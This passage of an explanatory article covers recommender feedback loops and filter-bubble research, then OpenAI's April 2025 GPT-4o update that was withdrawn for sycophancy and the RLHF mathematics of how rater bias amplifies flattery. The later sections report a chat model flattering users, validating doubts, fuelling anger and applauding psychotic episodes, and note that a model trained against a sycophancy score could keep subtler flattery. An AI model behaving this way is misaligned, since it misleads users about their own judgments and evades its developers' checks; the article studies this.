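Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but on toys OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems. Concentration rose less for the generative systems on toys partly because it started close to its maximum. Some of the narrowing also occurred in the codes. For office products, TIGER's ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The researchers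 ran each configuration only once and did not check the simulated customers against real ones, who can choose to buy nothing.

A language model can also add its own errors to the data a recommender learns from. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studies a system in which a language model infers a profile of each user from past choices, and the recommender trains on those profiles. On a film-rating dataset that records users' real occupations, 93% of the inferred occupations were wrong. The model described many users as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data.

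Park and colleagues retrained this system and two others over five rounds. As a stress test, they assumed that users consume everything the system recommends. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, so it was a fixed proxy error that the loop preserved but had little room to increase. But the recommendations shifted further towards popular items over the rounds, as they would in a self-amplifying loop.

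## Have recommender feedback loops produced filter bubbles?

The best-known claim about recommender loops comes from *The Filter Bubble* (2011), which is older than most of the simulations. In it, the American activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised search results and news feeds were enclosing each user in a private world of information. A website infers what people like from their clicks and shows them more of it, and their next clicks seem to confirm the inference. Pariser feared that people would gradually stop encountering views they disagreed with, and would not notice because they never see what the filter removed.

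Researchers can test three parts of the filter-bubble claim separately: that recommenders show people less from the other political side than they would otherwise see, that recommenders favour more extreme or hostile content, and that this exposure changes people's opinions. All three could be true without a self-amplifying loop, since a recommender could narrow everyone's feed by a fixed amount on the first day and never narrow it further.

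### Do people mostly see their own side?

Many Facebook users get more than half of their feed from sources that share their politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with the site's owner, Meta, to analyse what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from ones on the other side, with the rest coming from sources without a clear leaning. But only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side, and political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

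People choose their own friends, so these figures don't show how much the recommender contributed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. On Facebook, these users saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm had been narrowing their feeds to some extent.

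X, formerly Twitter, showed a different pattern. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in both the chronological and the algorithmic feed of several hundred users. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm therefore showed Democrats slightly more from the other side, whereas a filter bubble would have shown them less. Posts by political activists fitted Pariser's description better, since the algorithm gave a bigger boost to activists on each user's own side.

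Audits with automated accounts, or bots, have found leans of this kind on other platforms. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports a skew towards Republican videos, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), which used 360 bots, reports a skew to the left. A lean that affects everybody may matter politically, but it is not a personal bubble. To detect a bubble, the bots need viewing histories for the recommender to learn from. Most of the YouTube studies covered by *Systematic review* (2022) did not account for this personalisation.

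In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. Some bots replayed real people's viewing histories, while others replayed only the first part and then picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference in what they watched shows how much the person's own choices contributed. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos.

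A partisan viewing habit therefore tends to fade if the viewer accepts whatever YouTube recommends, which suggests a loop gain below 1. But bots have no tastes that could change, so the result doesn't cover how recommendations change what people want to watch.

Pariser was partly right about exposure. Facebook users see much more content from their own side than from the other, but few see only their own side, and their choice of friends probably explains much of the imbalance. There is also no sign that the imbalance was still growing in 2020. In an experiment that year, Nyhan and colleagues left some users' feeds unchanged, and the share of content from like-minded sources in those feeds stayed at about 54% for three months. Many of those users had been on Facebook for years, though, so a feedback loop could have levelled off before anyone measured it.

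### Does ranking by engagement favour hostile posts?

Social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Engagement is a proxy for what users value. Researchers call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and preferences people report when asked *stated preferences*.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by the algorithm and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together, and the users rated each one and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure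 of how much ratings ordinarily vary. A shift of 0.1 SD would move a rating from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The algorithm's choices were more partisan than the newest tweets (0.24 SD), more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD) and angrier (0.47 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (0.06 SD) but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm, so the proxy favoured it even though users preferred the political tweets in the newest-first selection.

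Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback, because it showed users fewer tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about 20. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because the other side's tweets were scarcer. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore produce something closer to Pariser's bubble than ranking by their clicks does. The result might differ with a larger pool of tweets, or if the engagement algorithm had not already selected half of them.

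This study compared the feeds at a single moment, so a fixed proxy error is enough to explain its result. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a language model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, expressed in posts available to 715 American users of X, and compared them with the values those users said they held. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed. It was −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted, and more strongly negative for Democrats than for Republicans.

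Their explanation is that people mostly like and repost what they agree with, but some replies are objections. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore bring the user more posts like the one that provoked it, and so more angry replies. This self-amplifying loop would be almost the reverse of Pariser's, because it would fill the feed with views the user dislikes. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether it happens. They had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and a small fraction of those were replies.

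Hostility may not attract extra engagement. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm could still spread hostility by promoting political posts in general.

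Facebook's algorithm also seems to favour incivility, since the users whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed saw less of it. But uncivil content made up only about 3% of what the control group saw in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. In a 2024 review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues concluded that few people see much false or inflammatory content, and that those who do are mostly a small fringe with strong motives to look for it.

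The best-supported part of the claim is that engagement ranking, at least on Twitter and X, shows people angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed of the accounts they follow would. The evidence that recommenders lead ordinary users towards ever more extreme material is much weaker, and the results from the YouTube bots suggest the opposite.

### Do feeds change political opinions?

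Most experiments on this question measure *affective polarization*, or how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares five experiments on real feeds in the United States. Its participant counts include control groups.

| Change to the feed | Platform | People | Length | Effect on feelings about the parties |
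|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the newest posts first | Facebook, Instagram | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Cutting posts from like-minded sources by a third | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Switching the algorithm on | X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Switching the algorithm off | X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Moving hostile posts down | X | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
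| Adding hostile posts | X | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Using five "prosocial" rankings | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The second row is the most direct test of Pariser's idea. During the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources' share of the posts users saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. More of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning than from sources on the other side. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. Users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which would have pushed a recommender that learned from those reactions back toward the old mix.

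Experiments with videos had a similar result. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube. After each video, a "slanted" version offered three videos from the same political side and one from the other, while a "balanced" version offered two from each side. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted version had little effect on opinions about policy. Each choice affected the next set of options, which created a small feedback loop, but the loop ended after at most five videos.

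Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of feeds instead of the mix of sources. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model to detect posts expressing hostility between parties or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. One group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group, and another saw 23% more. Feelings towards the other party warmed in the first group and cooled by a similar amount in the second, but both estimates were imprecise. For the first group, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While using the feed, the first group also felt less angry and the second angrier, though the researchers detected no such difference in the survey afterwards.

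The broadest test of alternative rankings ran on Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 election campaign. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from reliable and politically varied outlets. Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds.

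Sample size alone doesn't explain why some experiments found an effect and others didn't. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, smaller than the change Stray and colleagues found. A likelier explanation is that hostile posts affect people's feelings more than like-minded sources do. But the added news reduced polarization as much as demoting toxic posts did, which complicates this explanation.

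Opinions can also change while feelings about the parties stay the same. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who were switched, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who kept the chronological feed. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

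Feeds can therefore change political opinions, but the measured effects are small. The measurements also give little support to Pariser's claim that people become more partisan because they see too much of their own side.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

The feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the 2020 election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. They found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which made it look as if Facebook's algorithm protected users from misinformation.

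In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage. A rough calculation suggests that the measures would not account for all of it. Even if they caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content without them would have been 78% of the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76). The two research teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so this is only an indication.

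Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have been different if they had replaced Facebook's ranking system with a different alternative. But the criticism concerns Facebook's own feed, which that caveat doesn't cover. As safeguards against interference, the academics on the project had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, according to Nyhan and colleagues.

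*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two of the project's academics, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It adds that the findings are hard to replicate because they rely on Meta's own methods of classifying content.

The dispute most directly affects the findings on how the chronological feed changed what users saw. It also leaves open whether moving users off Facebook's normal algorithm, as it ran without the emergency measures, would have changed their attitudes. The experiment on like-minded sources is less affected, because the control group's share of such content stayed stable and the intervention still reduced it by a third.

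### How experiments on individuals can miss a loop

All these experiments on real feeds changed what a small fraction of each platform's users saw. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why this is a problem by comparing a platform to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, comparing the substations they changed with the ones they left alone would show almost no difference.

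The loop gain, g, determines how much an experiment could miss. A new ranking rule might directly shift each user's attitudes by 0.01 SD, too little for even the largest of these studies to detect. If everyone gets the rule, everyone's posts change slightly, and reading those posts shifts people again by g times the original amount. The total shift is 0.01 × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals 0.01 ÷ (1 − g) when g is below 1. The total is 0.02 SD if g is 0.5 and 0.1 SD if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the shift would keep growing until something else limited it. An experiment on a small, scattered sample would measure about 0.01 SD whatever the value of g.

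People who write posts may be an important part of such a loop. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval uncivil tweets received. If engagement ranking rewards politicians for being rude, readers in both the treatment and control groups see ruder politicians. For similar reasons, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a whole platform used them, but their experiment could not measure this.

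Switching off an algorithm may also not undo the effects it has already had, a problem called *hysteresis*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare experiments that switch off an algorithm to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users' fluency would hardly change, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

The experiment on X provides some evidence of hysteresis, because switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people new to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users who already had the algorithmic feed kept following the same kinds of account after leaving it. This could help explain why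 the chronological feed made so little difference on Facebook. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed on X may also react differently from those who hadn't.

These arguments weaken the null results but are not evidence for a loop. A slow loop involving everybody would be consistent with almost any result from a short experiment on individuals, so proponents need a test that could prove them wrong. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effects between new and long-standing Facebook users, which counts slightly against such a loop. The researchers agree, though, that their design could not capture influences that build up over years.

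A better experiment would randomise whole groups of connected people, so that participants' friends also get the new feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done this fully. Researchers could also vary the share of each group that gets the new feed. If the effect per person rises with that share, people are influencing one another. To test the recommender's role in the loop, a platform could keep retraining it on some groups' reactions while freezing it for others, and measure the difference between the two sets of groups every month for a year or more. A gap that kept widening would suggest a self-amplifying loop, while a gap that appeared at once and then stayed constant would suggest a fixed proxy error.

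## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chat assistant ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which give developers of chat assistants roughly the information that clicks give developers of recommender systems. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from two statements by OpenAI. The company published the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a fuller account of the training and review, on 2 May.

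### The rollout and the rollback

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to quickly limit the damage while it prepared a proper fix. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying to keep the service stable.

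*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgement. According to OpenAI's second statement, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. Examples like this show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was than the version it replaced.

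### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI builds each update from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, as in RLHF, towards replies that earn a higher reward.

That reward combines several signals with different weights, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers often combine many small changes to this process into one update after testing each separately.

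The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said the new signal, based on user feedback, had likely amplified the shift because such feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

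Changes that each pass a test on their own can fail when combined. In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 8 points on the primary signal and 5 on signals based on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average, and each of three changes moves 15% of the weight from the primary signal to user approval.

| Changes included | Weight on user approval | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply |
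|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| One | 15% | 7.55 | 6.45 |
| Two | 30% | 7.10 | 6.90 |
| Three | 45% | 6.65 | 7.35 |

With any one of these changes alone, the candid reply scores clearly higher than the flattering one. The flattering reply scores higher only when user approval has more than a third of the weight, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. The real signals and weights are not public, so the example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is coherent.

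In its first statement, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The two accounts are compatible, because a thumbs-up is short-term feedback that records how someone feels about a reply when they read it, before they can act on the advice. But in the second account, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes and was less certain how much each contributed.

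OpenAI also said it had seen ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets the assistant draw on a user's earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases. It had no evidence that memory "broadly increases" sycophancy.

### What commentators added

Some press coverage was more definite than OpenAI's own account. The Decoder reported without qualification that memory had strengthened the effect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that in OpenAI's view, other reward models had previously prevented "a spiral into sycophantic behavior". The word "spiral" suggests a self-amplifying loop, but OpenAI wrote only that its primary signal had held sycophancy in check.

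The software developer Simon Willison had been "very suspicious" of the memory feature, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) he accepted that OpenAI had not shown it to be the cause of the sycophancy. It also appeared to him that OpenAI had never used thumbs ratings to influence the model in this way, which surprised him because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

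In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, which makes that inference less certain. Both could be right if OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other way, perhaps to select training examples, and only made them a separate reward in April, but neither statement settles this.

In its statements, OpenAI also didn't identify the primary reward signal or explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward. The method matters because users don't see or rate the replies that a model writes during training. A reward model that predicts users' ratings could score those replies, as in ordinary RLHF, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it used one. It also didn't say which versions of ChatGPT had written the replies that users rated, which would help establish whether the episode involved a feedback loop.

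### Why the review missed it

OpenAI had several ways to catch a bad update before release, including A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Not described |
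| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model "feels" right in use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the checks that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The Model Spec discourages it, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but testers did not explicitly flag it during internal hands-on testing. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

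The A/B test had a more basic weakness. It counted thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If training succeeds in getting a model more thumbs-ups, the model will do better on such a test whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI did not spell this out, and wrote only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model's behaviour with the Model Spec and their own judgement. But their warning was vague, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison considered OpenAI's decision to overrule the experts on the basis of test results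 the biggest mistake of the episode.

### Promised changes

The two statements contain a long list of promises. The main ones were:

- to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good
- to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to add a trial phase for volunteers
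- to improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to change how OpenAI collects and uses feedback, with heavy weight on long-term user satisfaction
- to let users choose between several default personalities
- to announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations

If OpenAI had already had a sycophancy test and the habit of acting on testers' doubts, it might well have stopped the April update.

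OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Its plan to favour long-term satisfaction would replace one measure of approval with another. The new measure could be better, because people may regret following bad advice that pleased them at first. However, the recommender simulations show that a system rewarded over a longer period can also gain by changing what its users want.

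Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem. They doubted that small fixes would be enough and thought that solving it fully would take bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Later measurements

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and published its sycophancy results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a developer's report on safety tests of a model. OpenAI had collected conversations that resembled real use, scored the models' replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal, so that training directly discouraged flattery. According to the card, changing a system prompt is easier than this kind of training but has less effect on a model's behaviour.

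GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, so the rollback had evidently restored a model that still flattered people far more than necessary. The results also depend on how well OpenAI's scoring detects sycophancy. A model trained against such a score could learn to avoid the kinds of flattery it catches and keep the subtler kinds. The A/B result is somewhat more convincing than the test score because it comes from real conversations, but it doesn't rule this out.

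After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests shifted towards mental health and *emotional reliance* (unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT). In an addendum to the GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The next table covers the GPT-5 card and three later OpenAI documents: *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026). The percentages are the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy in conversations with simulated users that OpenAI designed to be difficult.

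| Model | Card published | Sycophancy result | Emotional reliance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (main model) | August 2025 | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o | None yet |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | None | Slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5, better than the August one |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | None | 96.3%, against 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | None | 96.1%, against 98.9% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant |

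OpenAI considered neither of the 2026 falls statistically significant, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies in tests with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance.

Measuring emotional reliance doesn't measure sycophancy. A model can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user dependent on it, and it can encourage dependence while giving accurate advice. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally before each launch, as it promised, but outsiders can't tell from the three cards after GPT-5's in the table whether the improvement has lasted. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests, too few to settle the question, suggested otherwise.

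### User feedback after the rollback

OpenAI has continued to train on users' reactions. GPT-5 came with a *router*, a component that decides which model answers each message. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer the responses, and measured correctness. The router only chooses between models, so a bias towards pleasing people would have less scope there than in the model that writes the replies.

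The training sections of the system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 say that the training data include information from users, but they don't say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still used as a reward.

Users also influenced OpenAI by complaining. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after strong objections (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more settings for tone.

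This was a decision by product managers, not an automatic reward, and people can want a warmer assistant without wanting a dishonest one. Still, the users who objected had asked OpenAI to restore a model with nearly three times GPT-5's sycophancy score. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, also did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the previous version of GPT-5, but the published results don't connect this difference to the feedback.

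OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, according to OpenAI. That figure understates demand, because free users could not choose the model. It may also represent many people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they tried to build their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

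In 2026, OpenAI also described a way to use feedback that gives users' approval less influence. Its cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 include a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The users' reports determine which conversations go into the test, but a separate model with web access judges whether the new answers are correct. The test in the GPT-6 Astra card uses the same kind of conversations and also checks whether the model repeats the error the user reported. This method works for mistakes that annoy users enough that they report them. It would be much less likely to find flattery, because a user who enjoys a flattering answer has little reason to flag it.

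## Can training on ratings produce flattery without a feedback loop?

OpenAI's statements about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o don't establish whether the model's flattery changed the ratings it later learned from. Flattery can grow without any such change. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, a reward based on their choices favours agreement from the start, and training harder on it produces more flattery even if the reward stays the same. This would be a fixed error in the proxy, like rewarding the cleaning robot for using bleach.

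### Do raters prefer agreement?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers used those features to predict which reply the crowdworkers had chosen, and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

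Any single feature made raters at most about 6% more or less likely to prefer a reply. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the data encouraged flattery in some ways and discouraged it in others.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how valid users' claims were and how far each reply supported those claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

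| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was weak overall, and in HH-RLHF it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. Even a dataset full of valid claims could lead to flattery, because a model might learn from it that agreement is generally rewarded.

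### How a fixed reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically what happens when a developer trains a model on a reward with this kind of bias. Suppose a prompt x contains a false belief. Let A(x, y) be 1 if reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

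where π_base is the model before this training, the KL term is the KL penalty, and β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the smaller the penalty. The exact solution is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

where r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the replies that the base model could already give. It makes high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely.

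The change in the rate of agreement is then

Cov(A, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

where the covariance is taken over the base model's replies. It is positive if the replies that agree with the user tend to be the ones with a high value of exp(βr), and in that case training increases sycophancy. When β is small, the condition is simpler still: agreement rises if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

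In an invented example, the base model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time. An agreeing reply gets a reward of 1.0 and a correction gets 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), which is about 1.65 when β is 1. The table also shows what happens if the rewards are swapped, and if the base model agrees only 1% of the time.

| β | Agreement earns more, base rate 40% | Correction earns more, base rate 40% | Agreement earns more, base rate 1% |
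|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% | 60% |

The row for β = 4 also describes four successive updates with β = 1, if each starts from the previous model and uses the same reward. Agreement would climb from 40% to 52%, 64%, 75% and 83%. This is not a feedback loop, because each update adds the same amount, 0.5, to the logarithm of the odds of agreement, however much the model already flatters. In the loop between the two invented ads, each round multiplied that logarithm, so a bigger lead produced a bigger gain. Rising sycophancy from one version to the next is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a loop.

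### When the base model is already certain

For replies that either agree or correct, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the change as

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting replies. If the base model never endorses the belief, p is 0 and the effect vanishes, because there are no agreeing replies for training to make more likely. If the model always endorses it, 1 − p is 0 and agreement has no room to grow.

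Near-certainty offers less protection. In the table's last column, a base rate of 1% barely changes under weak training but rises to 60% when β is 10.

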